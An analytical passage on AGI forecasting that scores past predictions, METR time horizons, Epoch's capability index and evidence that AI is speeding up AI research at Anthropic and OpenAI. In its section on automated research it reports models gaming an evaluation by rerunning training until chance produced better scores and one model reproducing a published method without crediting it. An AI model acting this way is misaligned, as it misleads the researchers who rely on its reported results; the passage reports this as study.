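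These examples are a poor sample of what company leaders have predicted. The site picks the "loudest" forecasts and had settled only five by September 2026, including one about radiologists made before 2020. It marked one as correct, the forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind model did so with 35 points out of 42. Some other bold forecasts from industry figures also turned out well. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy".

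### Were most forecasters too slow?

In October 2026, Todd compared how these groups' forecasts had done over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost all of them had underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders, the main exception, were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

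That means multiplying the wait a company leader predicts by a number between one and three. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had predicted AGI within five years. If the same range held for longer forecasts, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040. But the rule comes from forecasts about the next few months, and nobody has shown that it works for five-year forecasts.

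Todd's general conclusion seems right for mathematics, programming and revenue, but the method exaggerates it somewhat. Many of the panel's questions had deadlines at the end of 2026 or later. We know a forecast was too low as soon as AI passes it, but we can't be sure a forecast was too high until its deadline. Anyone who grades such questions in October will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may still turn out too high.

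The same problem is worse for the researchers' dates. A task with a median date of 2050 can be counted now only if AI has done it decades early. So far, these forecasts can only have been wrong by being too late, whereas the old forecasts of general AI could only have been wrong by being too early. It is fairer to take questions whose deadlines have passed and count errors in both directions. In Epoch AI's table, AI beat the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, two of them narrowly, and fell short on the fifth.

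This bias can't explain the largest errors, however, because those forecasts will look bad whatever happens on the remaining questions. AI's result on LiveCodeBench Pro was more than double Todd's forecast a year before the deadline, and AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem 28 years before the researchers' median forecast.

The errors are also less independent than they appear. A new way of training AI on problems with checkable answers can raise its scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the olympiad at once. A forecaster who didn't foresee this would have been wrong about all three. The results are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI on such problems, but weaker evidence that they underestimate it on everything.

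### Where slow forecasts were right

Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who had also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, wrote in October 2026 that there had been no such effects. Forecasts about the economy are harder to score than forecasts of test results, because nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without AI. But a forecaster who took the benchmark scores as a sign that AI was about to replace most office workers would have been badly wrong.

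Practical tasks give a similar picture. In January 2026, the writer of the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By mid-August the results were mixed:

| Area | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad: done | Paper for a top journal or conference: mathematics good enough, writing doubtful |
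| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a practiced top player: not done |
| Making games | Simple story game: probably done | Ten-hour adventure of high quality: not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Film good enough for a festival: not done |
| Organizing events | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

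The blogger judged that AI was becoming able to do these tasks 30% to 50% faster than expected in January, with mathematics furthest ahead. The wedding is the most useful case for judging general AI. No single step is difficult, but a planner has to negotiate with caterers, track replies for months and notice when something has gone wrong. The blogger thinks AI agents' poor reliability and judgment would hurt them most in a project like that. The blogger also admits choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI.

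Benchmarks share that bias. According to Epoch AI, the problems in RE-Bench are "clean" and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the tasks behind the time-horizon figures lack features of real work such as incomplete information and limited resources. Experts also disagree about whether gains in mathematics and programming will spread to other fields. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, 2025 was disappointing because people in the industry had hoped the gains would spread, and they mostly didn't.

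The Navier-Stokes result is evidence on the other side. Todd gave it only 7%, partly because solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, seemed quite different from having a new insight. But in mathematics, at least, success on benchmarks carried over to research, probably because a proof is as easy to check in research as in a test. An employer can't check a wedding plan or a business strategy that way.

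Revenue may be the best sign that AI is becoming more widely useful, because customers pay for what helps them. Epoch AI quotes Patel's observation that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect, and notes that revenue doesn't fit this pattern. But revenue is an imperfect sign of general ability, because a company can earn billions by selling to programmers alone.

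### Scoring "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario containing many checkable forecasts. It describes in detail how AI companies and their models grow through 2027, when, in the scenario, AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measured how closely events were following the scenario. They gave each quantity a pace multiplier, where 1 means exactly on schedule. If AI takes twelve months to make the progress it makes in nine months of the scenario, the multiplier is 0.75.

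In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65%. That average covers very different results:

- **Programming benchmark:** AI scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, up from 72%. The scenario had 85%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reached that value in June.
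- **Time horizon:** The pace was 1.04 compared with a typical run of their forecasting model, but 0.66 compared with the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category before averaging, which gave 58% to 66%. The average of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

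By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had more data, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the slowest, so part of the improvement probably comes from dropping those predictions. Revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

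The scenario's story has been less consistently accurate than its numbers. It correctly predicted that early personal-assistant agents would struggle to attract users, and that AI would be automating a lot of programming by early 2026. But the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects as it did in the scenario. The largest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, a mistake the 421 forecasters also made.

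Kurzweil also graded himself, and volunteers scored him far lower. Self-grading is less of a problem here because most of the quantities are public figures, and Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result. The exception is how much AI speeds up research inside the companies, which they had to estimate. This measure fell behind schedule mainly because they later lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

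A pace below 100% is also roughly what they should have expected, since their median dates for AGI were later than 2027. Events have still been closer to the scenario than to the forecasts of most superforecasters or AI researchers.

The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after it came out. At 90% of the scenario's pace this would take 37 months, and at 70% it would take 47, which gives a rough date between spring 2028 and early 2029. This assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace at 65%, which gave mid-2029 by the same arithmetic, but they moved the date to mid-2030 because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

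In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, which gives a Brier score of at least 0.92. The people best known for expecting fast progress had underestimated it. This outcome is less certain than a benchmark score, because METR would not have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

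## Extending measured progress to 2029

Another way to forecast general AI is to measure how fast AI has improved and extend the trend to the end of 2029. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. Its main attraction is that it is expressed in a skilled person's working time. Most people learn little from a benchmark score of 53%, but they know how long an afternoon or a working month is.

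### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the version in use by 2026. It has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2).
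2. METR connects an AI model to software tools and has it attempt each task six times. A program grades the attempts, and staff look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's successes and failures.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

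The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. To get 80%, (t/h)ᵏ has to equal ¼. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

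GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI spends working on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

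### Values and doubling times

| Published | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Too long to measure reliably |
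| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The two Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR. The Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The last row comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure and credits it to The Information. The figure is probably a 50% horizon, the level people usually quote.

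The horizon's doubling time has fallen since 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) then enlarged the set of tasks and calculated a doubling time of about 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. That is about 20% faster than the old tasks implied, so the choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the individual values. Faisal gives 3.6 months as the newest figure.

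The error bars on single models are very wide. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval spans nearly 15 months of progress.

METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results assuming that these times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from each other. This raised or lowered the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

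The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the tasks look twice as long as they are doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. An exception could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. In that case, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one.

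### The arithmetic to the end of 2029

To extend the trend, we multiply the latest horizon by two for every doubling that fits into the time left:

horizon at the end of 2029 = latest horizon × 2^(months left ÷ doubling time)

The end of 2029 is about 44 months after the May 2026 measurement. With a four-month doubling time, that allows 11 doublings, which multiply 3.1 hours by 2,048 (2¹¹) to give about 6,300 hours. The table repeats the calculation for the slower pace and for the November measurement, which leaves about 37 months. It treats a working week as 40 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

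| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 7 months | 6.3 | About 240 hours (six weeks) |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 4 months | 11 | About 6,300 hours (three years) |
| 40 hours, probably at 50%, November 2026 | 7 months | 5.3 | About 1,600 hours (nine months) |
| 40 hours, probably at 50%, November 2026 | 4 months | 9.3 | About 24,000 hours (12 years) |
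| 40 hours, probably at 50%, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10.3 | About 50,000 hours (25 years) |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting value. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, a four-month doubling time makes up the difference in about five months. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven cuts the first forecast by a factor of 26.

Even at the slow pace, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in September 2029, compared with April 2028 at the fast pace. Kwa and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real work. The pace matters more for a horizon of a working year, which would arrive in mid-2029 at the fast pace and in late 2031 at the slow one.

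The recent evidence favors the fast pace. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure is about twice that. But part of the speed-up may be temporary. AI companies have been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. That share can't grow forever, so progress could slow towards its old pace.

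The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR compared three curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the data showed no slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so we can't tell from the data whether growth will level off later. Shortages of chips, power or money could slow the trend, and AI that automates AI research could speed it up, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

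The largest numbers in the table are hard to interpret. Nobody has timed one person on a 50,000-hour software task, which would take about 25 years of full-time work, and companies give projects of that size to teams. It is safer to read the figure as "far beyond anything METR can test" than as a prediction about a particular kind of work.

### Epoch AI's index

The time horizon comes from one organization's tasks, so a measure built from other tests is a useful check. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time.

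An index like this solves a problem with single benchmarks, which are informative only while scores are well away from 0% and 100%. Suppose one model scores 93% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, and a newer model scores 96% and 50%. Only the hard test clearly separates them. Item-response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model at the same time. Because some models took both easy and hard tests, the method can place an old model that took only easy tests on the same scale as a new one that took only hard tests.

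The drawback is that the points have no everyday meaning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. We can only compare that score with others; we can't tell from it what the model can do. The score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and first came out in late 2024.

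METR used this index to find that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared the models' gains since October 2025 with those between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress in the earlier period was already fast as measured by METR's time horizons, which had begun to double more quickly in 2024. The index therefore suggests a second acceleration, at least at Anthropic.

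The two measures aren't fully independent, because most benchmarks, like most of METR's tasks, have answers that a computer can check. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the speed-up results only from METR's choice of tasks, but it doesn't show that AI is improving as fast at work that is hard to grade.

### Too few long tasks

METR's tests are nearly too easy to measure the best models. The enlarged set of January 2026 had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The other times were estimates. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

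Long tasks are expensive to time. To time three people on a one-month task, METR would have to employ three skilled programmers for a month each, and some of them might fail. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but their lengths are also estimates. The working-week figure is therefore less certain than the 110 minutes METR measured for o3.

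Task difficulty may also not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. METR assumes that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises about as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

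This weakens the older part of the trend more than the recent part. If we count back from o3's 110 minutes at the seven-month pace, the best models passed 30 minutes around the spring of 2024. Some of the growth before then was easy. The faster doubling since then came on tasks where greater length does mean greater difficulty, so the flat stretch can't explain it. But the finding shows that the relation between length and difficulty can change, and nobody has data on that relation at 6,000 hours.

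### Tests and real work

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unusually well suited to AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program could grade all of the original tasks, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be graded this way.

METR's own studies found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organized to use. The human times also come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code would need less time, so a one-week horizon represents less than a week of an experienced employee's work.

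The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar result at Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

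Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of the gap. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. Naam compared these data with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the real-world horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam's figures imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

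If we start from those 12 minutes in October 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives an 80% horizon of about nine hours by the end of 2029, and a four-month doubling time gives about 145 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Even these estimates may be too high, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The predicted horizons were converted from index scores, not measured directly by METR. Some real requests are also impossible, an objection Naam responds to. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length can't be done as described, no AI can reach an 80% success rate at any length. Four months is also a short time to measure a growth rate. Still, Hong's result and METR's own judgment tasks support the same conclusion, so anyone using the trend to forecast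 AI's usefulness at work should start from a much lower value than METR's.

One reply is that a shorter horizon in other fields needn't matter for long if it grows at the same rate as in software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with different starting values, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If some kind of work has a horizon one-hundredth as long as software's, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is 27 months at the four-month pace and almost four years at the seven-month pace. In the faster case, the 80% horizon would be 63 hours for this work when it reached 6,300 hours for software. In the slower case, it would be about two and a half hours for this work and 240 hours for software.

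The reply works only if growth in the lagging fields continues at the same rate. Somebody could build a test for each of the other fields METR studied, so they are weak evidence about the work that is hardest to test.

### How long a horizon would be general?

No horizon length is known to be equivalent to general AI. Even a three-year horizon, though few people at work plan a single task that far ahead, would not be enough to show that AI is general. The horizon describes what AI can do on one family of tasks, while most definitions of general AI depend on what it does worst. GPT-5 could do software tasks that take people more than two hours, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty outside the tasks that METR chose, since AI still fails some simple spatial reasoning problems that people solve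 quickly.

A very long horizon would be some evidence of broader ability. Anyone who works on one piece of software for three years has to remember earlier decisions, notice mistakes and change the plan when it stops working. An AI that did this reliably would need some substitute for long-term memory, and it could use the same skills elsewhere. It might still be poor at negotiating with a supplier or judging arguments.

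The trend is most relevant to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because METR chose its tasks to resemble work that helps AI research. If the 80% horizon passes a working year in 2029, AI will be able to do most of the engineering side of that job. The trend doesn't measure the judgment side, where the models failed in November.

The trend covers only part of what is required for Kurzweil's AGI, for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI), and for the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone. It suggests that AI will quite likely meet the standard in software work by the end of 2029, but law, teaching and management need their own evidence. So does the institute's requirement that AI cost no more than five times as much as human labor, because time horizons don't measure cost.

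The trend is almost irrelevant to the physical half of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and to the model car in the Metaculus test. It is also almost irrelevant to the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, because a judge could still recognize a program with a ten-year horizon as a machine in the first few minutes of conversation.

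## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend to 2029 assumes that the causes of past progress will continue at about the same rate. Until recently, progress came mostly from human researchers, and companies could add more of them only slowly. If AI takes over their work, progress could become much faster than the trend. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and most forecasters who think superintelligence could arrive in 2027 or 2028 base their argument on it.

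### The argument in four steps

1. AI does a growing share of the work of AI research.
2. This makes AI improve faster than it would with human researchers alone.
3. The gain outruns the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress keeps accelerating.
4. AI that is superb at AI research soon becomes superb at other cognitive work too.

Someone who accepts only the first two steps should expect a faster trend and a somewhat earlier date. The third step could bring the date forward by many years, and the fourth connects it to general AI.

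Some invented numbers show how the third step works. Suppose AI's ability at research doubles in 12 months, which doubles the effort available for the next doubling. The easiest ideas have already been found, so the next doubling takes more work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven, so progress speeds up. If each takes three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down.

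Researchers also need computer chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays the same, doubling research effort might multiply output by only about 1.4. In the first case, the next doubling would then take nearly 13 months instead of nine, and progress would slow there too.

### How much of the research AI can do

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on the first step, in two posts with the main title *Research acceleration*. In the newer one, published on November 18, 2026, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

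According to OpenAI's earlier post of September 6, *Research acceleration* (2026), that researcher was using just over $600 a day in mid-August. By then, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up by less than these numbers.

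These figures also cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Someone who has learned that an agent is bad at choosing experiments will stop asking it to, so the success rate won't reflect that weakness. Two other studies gave AI a whole research project instead.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Human researchers had recently published a good one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither model had seen their paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch AI adjusted for how slowly Sol's method ran. Sol apparently got this gain by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

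Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a person has to check every result for tricks like this, AI saves them much less time. Two newer models didn't fully solve the task either, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method without mentioning it.

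In the second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little headway on the questions, and the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both attempts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same study, says the agents lacked creativity and judgment.

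Three papers are a very small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since. But the two studies agree that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. This limits the speed-up. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher finishes each project at most twice as fast. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that the overall gain at Anthropic may already be more than twofold, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. One reader replied that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

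The evidence from public discoveries is also mixed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August that people were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. It found no dramatic change in optimizations, the category closest to AI research. But AI companies may well be keeping their best optimizations secret, so the strongest evidence on the second step has to come from inside a company.

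### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

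The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

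When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could show a single jump in early 2026, when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. A single jump would support the third step much less strongly, because it needn't lead to another.

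Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from other AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

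METR reached this conclusion after seeing more evidence than it could publish, which is a reason to believe it. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic's own statements have been more cautious than METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.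 In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling researchers

A company can make better AI by training it with more computing power or by finding better software methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to become twice as fast, software progress has to become three times as fast, because (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.

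Researchers also need experiments to find better methods. Cotra uses a simple formula in which their work and the computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of software progress = √(research labor × experimental computing)

If experimental computing stays on its normal trend, tripling the normal rate of software progress takes nine times the normal amount of research labor (√9 = 3). Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by now is about ten times. Each researcher would have to do ten days' work in a day. Giving each of them nine assistants usually wouldn't be enough, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one person.

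Cotra notes that this roughly matches reports from Anthropic's staff, who say the newest internal models make them about 12 times as fast. But the match could be a coincidence. The staff gave those answers in informal polls, by adding emoji to messages on the company's chat system. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

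### Would more experiments explain the speed-up?

METR found that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli objects that METR did not rule out the computing power used for experiments as an explanation. Anthropic has probably given its researchers more chips, because a company has good reason to do so when its researchers become more productive.

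Ryan Greenblatt built a model of how faster research work affects AI progress and wrote about the staff surveys in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Tadepalli uses the model to calculate that doubling experimental computing from its trend level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. In Cotra's formula, it would also reduce the labor speed-up needed to double progress from 9 times to 4.5 times. If labor and experiments mattered equally, as Tadepalli expects, doubling progress would require each to be only three times its normal level.

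The extra experiments may partly be an effect of AI, since AI agents write and run many of them, but that doesn't make the third step sound. AI can make better use of chips, but the company still has to buy them, and it can't triple the chips it uses for experiments every year for long. If chips account for half of the speed-up, less of it will feed back into further progress.

Tadepalli also thinks the staff's estimates are implausibly high. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's people or 30% of its computing power to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. From these answers, Tadepalli calculates that researchers work only about 1.3 times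 as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

OpenAI's question seems better than Anthropic's, because people have to weigh AI against something they value. Tadepalli gives an example of how a question like Anthropic's can mislead. He wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours with AI and thinks it would have taken a full week without it, a fivefold gain, but that task suited AI unusually well and doesn't represent a typical week. OpenAI's staff may still have undervalued AI, and their company may have gained less from it than Anthropic has. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be larger than 1.3.

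Google DeepMind's progress is weaker evidence for the same view. Its new Gemini models have largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If using AI to do research were already decisive, the company that did it best should be pulling ahead, though it may be doing so with models it hasn't released.

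These objections make the lower half of METR's range more believable than the headline "twice as fast" suggests, but they don't show that AI has failed to speed up research.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", turns these questions into dates with a computer model published in December 2025. Roughly, it works like this:

1. It extends METR's time horizon until AI can do tasks long enough to replace programmers. The project calls this an automated coder, and it arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
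2. It estimates how much AI's coding and its "research taste" speed up research. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. It feeds the faster progress back into AI's abilities, which speeds up research again, and continues to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI).

Nobody knows the right values for the inputs, so each forecaster gives a range for each input. The program runs many times with values drawn from those ranges. If SAR arrives by the end of 2028 in half of the runs, the model gives it a 50% chance by then.

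The project has changed its forecasts in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: median late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | SAR: 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
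| November 2026 | SAR: probably in 2027 (all forecasters). TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

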